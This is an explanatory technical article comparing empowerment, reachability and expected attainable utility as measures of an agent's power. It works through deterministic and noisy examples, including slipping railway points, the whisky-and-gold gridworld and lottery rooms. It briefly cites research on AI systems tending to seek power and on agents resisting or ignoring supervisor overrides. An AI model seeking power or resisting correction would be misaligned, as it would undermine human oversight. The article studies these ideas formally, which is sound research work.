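# How random dynamics make empowerment, reachability and attainable utility disagree as measures of power

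## What do the three measures count, and when do they agree?

A formal measure of power assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in. The number should be higher when the agent could bring about more outcomes from that situation, regardless of which outcomes it wants. Three such measures recur in work on artificial life, reinforcement learning and AI safety. Empowerment is the amount of information the agent can send into later states of the world through its actions. Reachability is the number of states the agent can get to. Expected attainable utility is how well the agent could do at a goal, averaged over many possible goals.

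Empowerment, reachability and attainable utility rank situations in the same order in simple worlds where every action has one fixed result, but their rankings differ once actions can fail or chance can determine the outcome.

### States, actions and channels

A cart is at a railway junction with two sidings. There are three states (junction, left siding, right siding), and at the junction the driver has two actions, steer left and steer right. A Markov decision process models this kind of situation with states, actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability p(s′ | s, a) for every next state s′. If the track switch always works, steering left leads to the left siding with probability 1. If the switch sticks one time in ten, steering left leads to the left siding with probability 0.9 and to the right siding with probability 0.1.

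For a fixed starting state, a table with actions as rows and end states as columns can list the probability that each action leads to each end state. Information theorists call such a table a channel, with actions as inputs and end states as outputs. If the agent takes several steps, the input can be a whole sequence of actions fixed in advance, which is the open-loop case. In the closed-loop case, the agent looks before each step and adjusts, which changes some of the numbers when there is noise to react to.

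### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain an observer is about its value before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values, and entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Entropy is 0 bits for a quantity with only one possible value, 1 bit for a fair coin, and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, since an observer who guesses heads is usually right.

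Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once the observer knows Y. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives the mutual information, the average amount an observer learns about X from seeing Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Now let A be the driver's action and S′ the siding where the cart ends up, with working points. A driver who always steers left produces the same end state every time, so the mutual information between action and siding is zero. Steering left nine times in ten gives 0.469 bits, and steering each way half the time gives 1 bit. The railway is the same in all three cases and only the driver's habits differ. Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the best case over all of them:

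C = max over p(a) of I(S′; A)

These are textbook definitions, in the form that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give them.

### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a utility function that would work for any body in any surroundings, whereas designers of adaptive systems usually write a new one by hand for each task. They were motivated by cases where having options seems good in itself, such as high rank among chimpanzees, money, and the number of moves open to an Othello player. On their account, an agent has no control if it has a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result, but it has two futures to choose from if it can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states.

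Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. For n steps, the input is the whole sequence of n actions and the output is what the agent senses after the last one. Empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. Salge and colleagues point out that the mix of actions that achieves this capacity is used to score the state, and generally differs from the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment.

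In their first illustration, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless square grid, where it could move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, and its empowerment is the logarithm of that number: 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.93 bits for five (61 cells). They then added a box. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, so empowerment falls slightly near it. A box that the agent can see and push raises five-step empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the end state now includes the box's position. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. So empowerment depends on what the agent senses as well as on what it can affect. This distinction matters only when part of the state is hidden, because for an agent that observes the whole state, the output of the channel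 is the state it ends in.

### Reachability

Support reachability is the number of states that some course of action reaches with any probability above zero. An end state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a certain one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same criterion to define the set of states that an agent can reach after a given action. Other notions of reachability weight outcomes by probability or delay, but they all give the same count when every action has a fixed result and the horizon is fixed.

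### Expected attainable utility and POWER

Some researchers expected highly capable AI systems to seek power over their surroundings in pursuit of almost any objective, while others thought this fear projected human instincts onto machines. To make the first claim precise, Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. The optimal value V(R, s, γ) is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve from state s onwards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

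Averaging the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions nearly gives what they wanted, but it has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals, corrects for both:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of (V(R, s, γ) − R(s))

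Expected attainable utility keeps the average over goals and drops the long future. The agent acts once, or carries out one plan, lands in an end state and collects that state's reward:

U(s) = average over r of the max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) r(s′)

The simplest distribution of goals draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues use this distribution in their small examples.

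The simplification loses nothing if every end state is terminal, meaning that the agent stays there for good. The reward r(s′) then repeats forever, so its discounted total is r(s′) × γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front of POWER cancels the fraction. POWER and U also agree in the limit as γ goes to 0, where only the next state matters.

In between, they can differ. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent in one state can either stay put or step to a neighbouring state whose only exit leads back. Looking one step ahead, the agent has two options and U is 2/3. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises to 1, because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can only be there every other step.

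### The deterministic case

If each action a leads to exactly one end state, f(a), and k different end states are reachable, then reachability is k by definition.

The argument for empowerment goes back to Klyubin and colleagues, who applied the result to their grids, and Salge and colleagues wrote out the proof. Because the action fixes the end state, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the end state, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and the mutual information reduces to H(S′). With k possible end states, this entropy is at most log₂ k, because by Jensen's inequality the average of log₂(1/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/p, which is k. The agent reaches this maximum by picking one action for each end state and choosing among those actions with equal probability, so empowerment is log₂ k. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the same proof for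 action sequences of any fixed length.

Expected attainable utility is the average, over goals, of the most reward the agent can earn. An action that leads to f(a) earns only r(f(a)), so the most the agent can earn for a given goal is the largest of k rewards. If the rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the chance that all k fall below x is xᵏ. The expected maximum is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1).

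The junction with two sidings has k = 2, so its reachability is 2, its empowerment is 1 bit and its expected attainable utility is 2/3. A yard with four sidings has k = 4, so its reachability is 4, its empowerment is 2 bits and its expected attainable utility is 4/5. A dead end and the five-step grid cover other values of k.

| Situation | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility |
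|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| Junction, two sidings | 2 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Yard, four sidings | 4 | 2 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| Open grid, five steps | 61 | 5.93 | 61/62 ≈ 0.984 |

Each column rises with k, so all three measures rank these situations alike. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a measure of human power that gives the same ranking. It is based on goal attainment and doesn't involve a channel, yet it also equals log₂ k when a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty. This agreement is easy to achieve, because any quantity that depends only on the number of options and grows with it will rank these situations the same way.

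The measures also agree only about order. Going from two sidings to four doubles reachability, adds one bit of empowerment, and raises expected attainable utility by 0.133, leaving little room for further gains below its limit of 1. These different curvatures matter as soon as anyone averages the scores. Turner and colleagues do this when they call one action more power-seeking than another, because they compare the expected POWER of the states that follow.

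Suppose one lever always sends the cart to the two-siding junction, and another sends it to the dead end or the four-siding yard with equal probability. Average reachability is 2 for the first lever and 2.5 for the second. Average empowerment is 1 bit for both. Average expected attainable utility is 0.667 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The three measures therefore rank the levers differently, even though they rank the three destinations in the same order.

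### What the agreement depends on

The proof assumes that all three measures use the same fixed horizon. Suppose the cart can go from junction X to either of two dead ends, while the only track out of junction Y leads to the four-siding yard. In one step, the cart can reach two end states from X and one from Y. In two steps, it can still reach only two from X but four from Y. All three measures therefore rank X higher at one step and Y higher at two, so they agree whenever they use the same horizon. One-step empowerment and two-step reachability would disagree, because the first ranks X higher and the second ranks Y higher.

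Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for depending on the horizon n. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between odd and even n and never converges, whereas POWER converges as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The objection has some merit. Although γ also sets a timescale, it is part of the agent's own decision problem, while the analyst usually chooses n.

A further assumption is that only the end state counts. Suppose two tracks leave a junction, and each passes through a station on its way to a terminus. On one railway, each station leads only to its own terminus. On another, a second set of points lets the cart go from either station to either terminus. Both railways offer two stations after one step and two termini after two, so reachability is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But if both stations and termini carry rewards, the best total for the trip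 averages 4/3 with the second set of points and 37/30 without it, because the second set always lets the driver combine the better station with the better terminus.

Turner and colleagues raise this objection with a similar pair of worlds, and they acknowledge that a capacity defined over whole trajectories might answer it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a definition of that kind. In a deterministic world, this capacity equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, so it is 2 bits for the railway with four routes and 1 bit for the railway with two.

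The last assumption is that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. The distribution need not be uniform, because the expected maximum of k independent draws rises with k for any non-constant distribution with a finite mean. But the rewards must be independent. If all end states always had the same reward as one another, expected attainable utility would be 1/2 at the dead end, the junction and the yard, and adding sidings would not increase it.

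The measures can disagree more when goals concern only some of the states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a deterministic case in which a robot chooses what a person's controls will affect. Under the first policy, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, but the way to every goal is blocked. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of capacity. Under the second policy, the switches are frozen and the person can move to any one of four goals at any of the three steps, or never move, which gives 13 trajectories and about 3.7 bits. Capacity is far higher under the first policy, but the person attains each goal with probability 0 under that policy and probability 1 under the second.

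Ji and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that vary more in some directions than in others. In a given state, the mutual information between an agent's skills and its future can be arbitrarily large while the agent's average gain from choosing the right skill is arbitrarily close to zero. Neither result requires randomness in the world, so when capacity and utility disagree in a random world, the randomness may not be the cause. A comparison isolates the effect of randomness only if it holds the horizon, the end-state rule and the goal distribution fixed.

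### Where the proof breaks

The deterministic proof relies on the action determining the end state. If the points slip one time in ten, this no longer holds, and the chance of a slip enters the three calculations at different places.

Reachability does not change, since both sidings were already in the count. For empowerment, H(S′ | A) = 0 no longer holds. An observer who knows which way the driver steered still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about where the cart is, and the capacity calculation has to subtract it. The agent also can't always maximize mutual information by making the end states equally likely, because an action that reaches a rare state may do so too unreliably to be worth using as a signal. Counting end states therefore no longer gives the empowerment, so Salge and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a trial distribution over actions and improves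 it step by step until the mutual information stops rising.

For expected attainable utility, the step that replaced the best action with the best reward no longer holds. An action's expected reward is now a weighted average, Σ p(s′ | s, a) r(s′), so even the best action's expected reward cannot exceed the highest reward among the reachable states. Both formulas still hold as upper bounds. With k end states in the support, empowerment is at most log₂ k and expected attainable utility is at most k/(k + 1). How far each measure falls below its bound depends on the pattern of the noise, and the two need not fall by the same proportion.

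## What does an unreliable actuator do to each measure?

An actuator is whatever turns an agent's chosen action into an event in the world, such as a motor, a hand or the points on a railway. It slips when an action produces the outcome of a different action. The simplest example is the junction with two sidings, where the driver steers left or right. The cart ends up in the intended siding with probability 1 − p and in the other with probability p.

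### Three calculations for one slip

Reachability is 2 for every value of p. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, either action can lead to either siding, and when p is 0 or 1, the two actions lead to different sidings.

For empowerment, start from the mutual information, H(S′) − H(S′ | A). An observer who knows which way the driver steered still faces a biased coin that comes up "wrong siding" with probability p. The entropy of such a coin is the binary entropy:

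h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This remaining uncertainty is the same for both actions, so it doesn't depend on how often the driver steers each way. The driver can therefore maximize mutual information simply by making H(S′) as large as possible. Steering each way half the time makes the sidings equally likely and gives H(S′) = 1, so

C = 1 − h(p)

For expected attainable utility, let the sidings carry rewards r₁ (left) and r₂ (right). Steering left earns (1 − p)r₁ + p r₂ on average, and steering right earns p r₁ + (1 − p)r₂. Both are equally far from the midpoint of the two rewards, one above it and one below, and the driver picks the higher:

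(r₁ + r₂)/2 + |1 − 2p| × |r₁ − r₂|/2

With independent uniform rewards the midpoint averages 1/2 and the gap |r₁ − r₂| averages 1/3, so

U = 1/2 + |1 − 2p|/6

A driver with no influence would still average 1/2, so the value of control is only the part of the average above 1/2. The last column gives the share of that part that remains despite the slipping.

| Slip probability p | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility | Share of the gain over 1/2 |
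|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.919 | 0.663 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.633 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.189 | 0.583 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.533 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0% |

At p = 0.5 the two actions have identical effects, and steering makes no difference to where the cart goes.

### Why one curve bends and the other is straight

Expected attainable utility is 2/3 − p/3 for p up to 0.5. Slips happen on a fraction p of trips, and each one swaps the better siding for the worse one, which lowers utility by 1/3 on average. This average loss is the same however often slips happen, so expected attainable utility falls linearly with p.

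Empowerment behaves differently because slips also create uncertainty about the trips that went well. Suppose the driver uses a thousand trips to send a message, with left for 0 and right for 1, and the points slip one time in a hundred. About ten trips go wrong. If the receiver knew which ten, it could reverse those readings and recover the whole message. But the receiver sees only which siding each cart ended up in, and identifying the trips that slipped would take about 81 bits. So at most about 919 of the 1,000 bits can get through, a loss of about 8 bits per slip.

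At slip rate p, the slope of the capacity curve is −log₂((1 − p)/p), so the curve becomes infinitely steep as p approaches 0. A slip rate of one in a thousand reduces empowerment by about 1.1% but the gain in utility by 0.2%. At one in a hundred, the losses are 8.1% and 2%. Both losses shrink as slips become rarer, but the loss of empowerment shrinks more slowly than the slip rate.

At the other end the capacity curve flattens. Write d for 1 − 2p, the lead that the intended siding has over the other. Then

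C = ((1 + d)/2) log₂(1 + d) + ((1 − d)/2) log₂(1 − d)

When d is small, the two logarithms are nearly equal and opposite and have nearly the same weights, so they almost cancel, leaving an empowerment of about 0.72 d² bits. Halving d therefore divides empowerment by about four, but only halves the gain in utility. At p = 0.4, the cart still goes where the driver wants on three trips out of five, but the driver keeps only a fifth of the utility gain and under 3% of the empowerment that a reliable actuator would give.

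The curvature matters when these measures are used to decide what to repair. Cutting a set of points' slip probability from 0.5 to 0.4 raises expected attainable utility by 0.033, and so does cutting it from 0.1 to 0. The first repair raises empowerment by 0.029 bits and the second by 0.469 bits. An engineer who valued repairs by empowerment would therefore pay about sixteen times as much for the second as for the first, while one who valued them by expected attainable utility would pay the same for both.

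Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in an example where an agent moves left, right, up or down from a central state into one of four absorbing states. The degree of "commitment" is the extra probability, above an even spread, that each action puts on its own target. They had proved that mutual information sets a lower bound on the average reward of the best behaviour, for goals that draw each state's reward from a bell curve centred on zero. The true average was far above this bound when commitment was low and came closer to it as commitment rose. The slipping points follow the same pattern under that goal distribution, with the ratio of the true average to the bound rising from about 2.3 at p = 0 to about 16 at p = 0.4. So high empowerment guarantees some attainable utility in this setting, but near-zero empowerment is weak evidence that the agent can achieve little.

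### Three ways to fail half the time

The behavior of a faulty actuator when it slips matters, as well as how often it slips. For example, three sets of points could each obey the driver exactly half the time but differ in what happens on the other half of the trips.

When a hidden failure occurs, the cart goes to a random siding. Half of these trips end in the intended siding anyway, so this is the slip model with p = 0.25. With failures to the right, the cart rolls into the right siding whenever the points don't respond, so steering right always works and steering left works half the time. With visible failures, the cart stays at the junction, where anyone can see that it hasn't moved.

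| What happens on a failure | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart goes to a random siding | 2 | 0.189 | 0.583 |
| Cart goes to the right siding | 2 | 0.322 | 0.583 |
| Cart stays at the junction | 3 | 0.5 | 0.583 |

The last column is constant because the average reward is the same whether a failure of the points leaves the cart at a siding or at the junction. When the points work, the driver gets the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. When they fail, the driver's choice doesn't affect the cart's destination, so the reward averages 1/2 over all goals. Half of 2/3 plus half of 1/2 is 7/12, or 0.583.

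Empowerment varies because the outcomes reveal different amounts about the steering. If the cart stays put, an observer learns nothing about the steering, but a cart in either siding shows which way the driver steered, so half the trips carry a full bit. If failures go to the right, a cart in the left siding proves that the driver steered left, while a cart in the right siding is ambiguous. If failures are hidden, no outcome proves which way the driver steered, and the observer can never do better than three-to-one odds.

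If the driver steers each way half the time, an observer's best guess of the driver's action after a single trip is right with probability 0.75 for all three devices. The devices differ in capacity because they differ in how certain the observer can be on each particular trip. That certainty matters for sending long messages, since the receiver can discount the doubtful trips, but it makes no difference to a driver who wants a particular siding and gets one attempt. Whether the failure was visible would matter a good deal to a driver who could try again, but these one-step scores don't include further attempts.

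The visible failure also stands out under reachability, but here the reason is that it makes the junction a third possible end state. The junction counts only because the points sometimes fail. Repairing the points would lower reachability from 3 to 2, but double empowerment and raise expected attainable utility to 0.667.

A slight improvement to the points with hidden failures would also break these ties in utility. The two measures would then rank the devices in opposite orders, because those points would be ahead on utility but still far behind on empowerment.

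### Finding the best mix of actions

When slips are symmetric, the best input uses left and right equally often, since nothing distinguishes them. When failures go to the right, only the right action is reliable, and it isn't obvious how often the driver should use each.

Let x be the probability of steering left. The cart reaches the left siding with probability x/2. Steering right leaves no uncertainty about the result and steering left leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is h(x/2) − x. At x = 1/2 this is 0.311 bits. Setting the derivative to zero gives

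½ log₂((1 − x/2)/(x/2)) = 1

The ratio inside the logarithm must therefore be 4, so x/2 = 1/5 and x = 2/5. The driver achieves the capacity, h(1/5) − 2/5 = 0.322 bits, by steering left two times in five and right the other three.

Steering left less often helps because half of those trips end in the right siding, making it harder to tell from an arrival there which way the driver steered. The driver must still steer left sometimes, since always steering right sends no information.

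With dozens of actions and outcomes, solving such equations by hand is hopeless, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does the job numerically. In the form that Salge and colleagues give, it starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats two operations. It first scores each action by how much that action's outcomes stand out from the average over all actions:

score(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂( p(s′ | a) / p(s′) )

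Here p(s′) is the overall probability of the outcome under the current mix of actions. The procedure then multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power of its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely, but as they do, their outcomes look more like the average and their scores drop. The procedure settles when every action still in use has the same score.

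| Round | Probability of steering left | Score for left | Score for right | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In every round, the true capacity lies between the current mutual information and the highest score, so the gap between them bounds the error. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a gap of this kind to certify their capacities to within 10⁻⁸ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Salge and colleagues warn that an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because each update multiplies the previous probability.

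The 2/5 to 3/5 split comes from a lemma by Ji and colleagues, who apply it to skill-learning algorithms. These algorithms train an agent, without any reward, to acquire behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Two well-known ones, Variational Intrinsic Control and DIAYN, in practice choose among a finite set of skills with equal probability. The lemma shows that this can achieve less than the capacity. The shortfall at these points is small, about 0.011 bits or 3%, but equal probabilities are not generally optimal once actions differ in reliability. Ji and colleagues also prove that a continuous skill variable removes the problem. For example, a driver can achieve the best mix by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and steering left whenever it is below 0.4.

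### Inverted controls

The formulas for slips are symmetric around p = 0.5. At p = 1, every action produces the opposite of its usual result, but empowerment returns to 1 bit and expected attainable utility to 2/3, because an agent that knows about the reversal can choose the opposite action.

A driver who doesn't know p steers towards the better reward and earns 2/3 − p/3 on average, which keeps falling after p = 0.5. At p = 1, this driver always ends up in the wrong siding and earns 1/3, less than the 1/2 that a driver with no control would average. The absolute value around 1 − 2p in the formula for U is based on the assumption that the driver knows p. The attainment probability of an outcome (the highest probability with which any policy brings it about) relies on the same assumption. It is 1 for each siding at p = 1 because a policy that gets there exists, even if this driver wouldn't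 know to follow it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result about this failure. They study goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting trajectory, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from the trajectory. Suppose someone rewires the interface so that pursuing one goal produces the trajectories that pursuing another used to produce, and the person carries on as before. Goal revelation doesn't change, because the same trajectories still distinguish the same goals. But if the rewiring gives every goal the trajectories of a different goal, and pursuing one goal never used to achieve another by accident, then the person now has probability 0 of attaining whichever goal they pursue.

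Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a numerical case with two goals, in which the working interface delivers the intended goal nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both. An onlooker can identify the goal on every successful trip, which gives 0.9 bits of revelation. Swapping the two outcomes leaves revelation at 0.9 bits but lowers the person's chance of success from 0.9 to 0 for each goal. They also compute a guaranteed minimum for revelation from the chances of success alone, and the swap lowers this minimum from 0.531 bits to 0. The 0.531 figure equals the capacity of points that slip one time in ten, because someone who knows only that the person succeeds nine times in ten has to allow for the worst case, in which every failure at one goal looks like a success at the other.

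The proposition is about revelation under fixed behaviour, not empowerment, but channel capacity has the same limitation, because renaming a channel's rows or columns doesn't change the largest mutual information it can carry. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no statistic that is unchanged by relabelling can guarantee that a person attains anything. They trace a one-step version of the point to Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who observed in 2022 that scrambling the key bindings of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. Reddy and colleagues responded by adding a term for how strongly a user's commands depend on the current state, on the assumption that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to score attainment directly, which doesn't require that assumption but does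 require a model of how the person behaves when pursuing each goal, and the score's accuracy depends on that model.

How much this counts against empowerment depends partly on which channel the analyst uses. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows the state of the world from that of an agent that doesn't. The wiring can be treated as part of that state, with normal and crossed equally likely. If the driver knows the wiring, capacity is 1 bit in either case, so the average is 1 bit. If the driver doesn't know it, the relevant channel is the average of the two, in which each action leads to each siding half the time. Capacity is then 0 and expected attainable utility is 1/2. Both measures can therefore reflect the agent's ignorance, provided that its uncertainty is included in the probabilities.

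Neither calculation accounts for confident error. A driver who is wrongly sure that the wiring is normal will compute 1 bit of empowerment and an expected attainable utility of 2/3, but get only 1/3. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's estimate of its empowerment can only be as accurate as its model of the world.

### The whisky cell

In the whisky and gold environment, a standard test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent can choose to ruin its own actuator. It walks across a small grid to a gold coin worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points. Drinking sets its exploration rate to 0.9, so a random direction replaces the chosen one on nine moves in ten. The agent can observe whether it has drunk, so the sober and drunk versions of a cell are separate states and can have different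 power scores. The desired behaviour is to walk around the flask. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits these environments, describes the task in the same terms.

Over one move, an agent in a cell with four open neighbours has reachability 4, empowerment of 2 bits and expected attainable utility of 4/5 if its moves always work.

After the whisky, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and in each of the other three with probability 0.225. All four neighbours are still possible, so reachability stays at 4. By symmetry, the best input uses the four directions equally, which makes the end states equally likely. Their entropy is 2 bits, falling to 1.980 bits once the observer knows the agent's choice, so the capacity is about 0.02 bits. The reasoning about the failing points also applies to expected attainable utility. One move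 in ten earns the best of four rewards, 0.8 on average, and the other nine earn an average reward of 0.5, so expected attainable utility is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

| State of the agent | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Drunk | 4 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

An agent that drinks keeps all of its reachability, a tenth of its utility gain over 1/2 and about a hundredth of its empowerment. The actuator now works one time in ten, and as in the two-siding case, the utility gain is proportional to that probability and empowerment is roughly proportional to its square. A wall on one side of the cell would change none of these figures, because an agent that walks into a wall stays put, and staying put would replace the missing neighbour as the fourth outcome.

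For this task, a loss of nine tenths is about right. In open space the drunk agent moves towards the gold at an average of 0.1 cells per move (0.325 forwards minus 0.225 backwards), compared with 1 for a sober agent, and the 5 points from the flask offset only five extra moves. The unchanged count of 4 doesn't reflect this damage at all, and the 99% loss overstates it. But a designer who had to infer the agent's intentions from its movements would find the drunk agent almost impossible to read, and the empowerment figure reflects that difficulty accurately.

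These calculations use the chosen move as the input to the channel. If the input were the executed move, drinking would appear harmless, because an executed step to the left still leads to the cell on the left. The same ambiguity affects learning algorithms. Leike and colleagues point out that Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from each state, treats walking straight to the gold as the best plan after drinking, although the drunk agent can hardly carry it out. Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, so it learns that drinking leads to poor results.

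Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, turned this observation into a theory. Their model is a Markov decision process with an added rule for how the executed action depends on the chosen policy, which covers both damaged actuators and human overrides. They prove that any agent satisfying the Bellman optimality equations, the target of Q-learning, has the values and policy that would be optimal if nothing interfered with its actions. Such an agent won't resist a supervisor's override, which can be desirable, but it also won't detect or avoid damage to itself. Leike and colleagues had attributed the contrast to whether an algorithm learns from its own current behaviour (on-policy, like Sarsa) or not (off-policy, like Q-learning), but Langlois and Everitt show that one natural extension of Sarsa also ignores the modifications.

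Expected attainable utility averages optimal values over goals. If an analyst took those values from a Q-learner trained in the whisky environment, the drunk cell would score 0.80, the same as the sober one. The analyst has to include the actuator fault in the transition probabilities before computing the values.

### Faulty sensors

So far the agent has seen the result of its action perfectly. The channel runs from the agent's actuator to its own sensors, so a fault in either lowers empowerment.

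Suppose the points at the junction never slip, but the lamp that shows the driver which siding the cart is in is wrong one time in ten. The channel from steering to lamp has the same probabilities as when the points slip one time in ten and the lamp is always right, so empowerment is 0.531 bits in both cases. If both the points and the lamp can fail this way, the lamp disagrees with the steering when exactly one of them fails, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

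| Fault | Reachability | Empowerment at the sensor (bits) | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points slip one time in ten | 2 | 0.531 | 0.633 |
| Lamp errs one time in ten | 2 | 0.531 | 0.667 |
| Both | 2 | 0.320 | 0.633 |

The lamp has no effect on expected attainable utility because the rewards depend only on which siding the cart reaches, and the lamp doesn't change that. When both faults are present, repairing the lamp raises empowerment from 0.320 to 0.531 bits and leaves expected attainable utility at 0.633.

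The contrast is greatest when the lamp is dead. Empowerment is then 0, which Salge and colleagues liken to the agent's death, yet the driver can still deliver the cart to either siding without fail. Someone who cares only about where the cart goes can avoid this result by measuring capacity from actions to states instead of to sensor readings. Salge and colleagues intend the sensitivity to perception, because they want a quantity that an organism could work out from its own experience, and an influence that the organism never perceives can't guide it.

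The faulty lamp doesn't lower expected attainable utility only because there is a single step and the rewards depend on the true state. If the driver's goal were to see a particular lamp light up, utility would fall to 0.633, as it does when the points slip. If the line continued to a further junction, a driver who misread the lamp could set off from the wrong siding with the wrong plan.

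## What do the measures say where chance settles the outcome?

When an actuator slips, the agent's choice usually still shifts the odds, but in other situations chance settles the result whatever the agent does. Suppose one room has two doors, each of which reliably leads to a different state. A second room has several buttons, and every button sends the agent to one of the same 100 states with equal probability.

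Reachability is 2 in the room with two doors and 100 in the lottery room. Empowerment is 1 bit with the doors and 0 with the lottery, where every button gives the same probabilities, so the end state carries no information about which one the agent pressed. Expected attainable utility is 0.667 with the doors and 0.5 with the lottery. For any one goal, each lottery button is worth the average reward of the 100 states, and the expected value of that average is 1/2 when rewards are independent and uniform.

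Empowerment and expected attainable utility give the lottery room the same score as a dead end, while reachability scores it far higher than the two doors. Counts of reachable states have a similar weakness over long horizons, because a random walk may eventually visit every state without anyone steering it.

### A little control over the lottery

Now suppose the lottery room has 100 buttons, one for each state, and the chosen button works one time in ten. The other nine times, the lottery runs as before. Since the lottery can also land on the chosen state, that state comes up with probability 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109, and each of the other 99 with probability 0.009.

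By symmetry, pressing every button equally often achieves the capacity. The end states are then equally likely, so their entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Knowing which button was pressed leaves 6.40 bits of uncertainty about the end state, so the capacity is 0.24 bits. One press in ten earns the best of 100 rewards and the rest earn an average reward, so the expected attainable utility is 0.1 × 100/101 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.549.

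| Room | Reachability | Entropy of the end state (bits) | Entropy left once the action is known (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reliable doors | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Lottery, no control | 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Lottery, 10% control | 100 | 6.64 | 6.40 | 0.24 | 0.549 |

Compared with 100 buttons that always work, the buttons with 10% control keep a tenth of the gain in expected attainable utility over 1/2 and 3.6% of the empowerment. The drunk agent in the whisky cell also controlled one move in ten, but it kept only about 1% of its empowerment. The buttons keep more because a success is easier to recognise among 100 states. The chosen state is about 12 times as likely as any other, whereas the drunk agent's chosen direction is only 1.4 times as likely as each of the others. With 30% control, the lottery room would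 have more empowerment than the two doors, but still less expected attainable utility.

### Why the lottery cancels

In the pure lottery room, an observer has 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the end state whether or not they know which button was pressed. Mutual information is the uncertainty without that knowledge minus the uncertainty with it, so the lottery's randomness cancels out and the result is zero.

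The same holds for any random element L that is independent of the action and of the rest of the outcome, because independent entropies add:

H(S′, L) = H(S′) + H(L)

H(S′, L | A) = H(S′ | A) + H(L)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes H(L). This works for every way of choosing actions, so the capacity doesn't change either.

Suppose the agent in the two-door room draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 on its way out, and the end state records both the door and the number. Reachability rises from 2 to 200. The two entropies rise from 1 to 7.64 bits and from 0 to 6.64 bits, but empowerment is still 1 bit.

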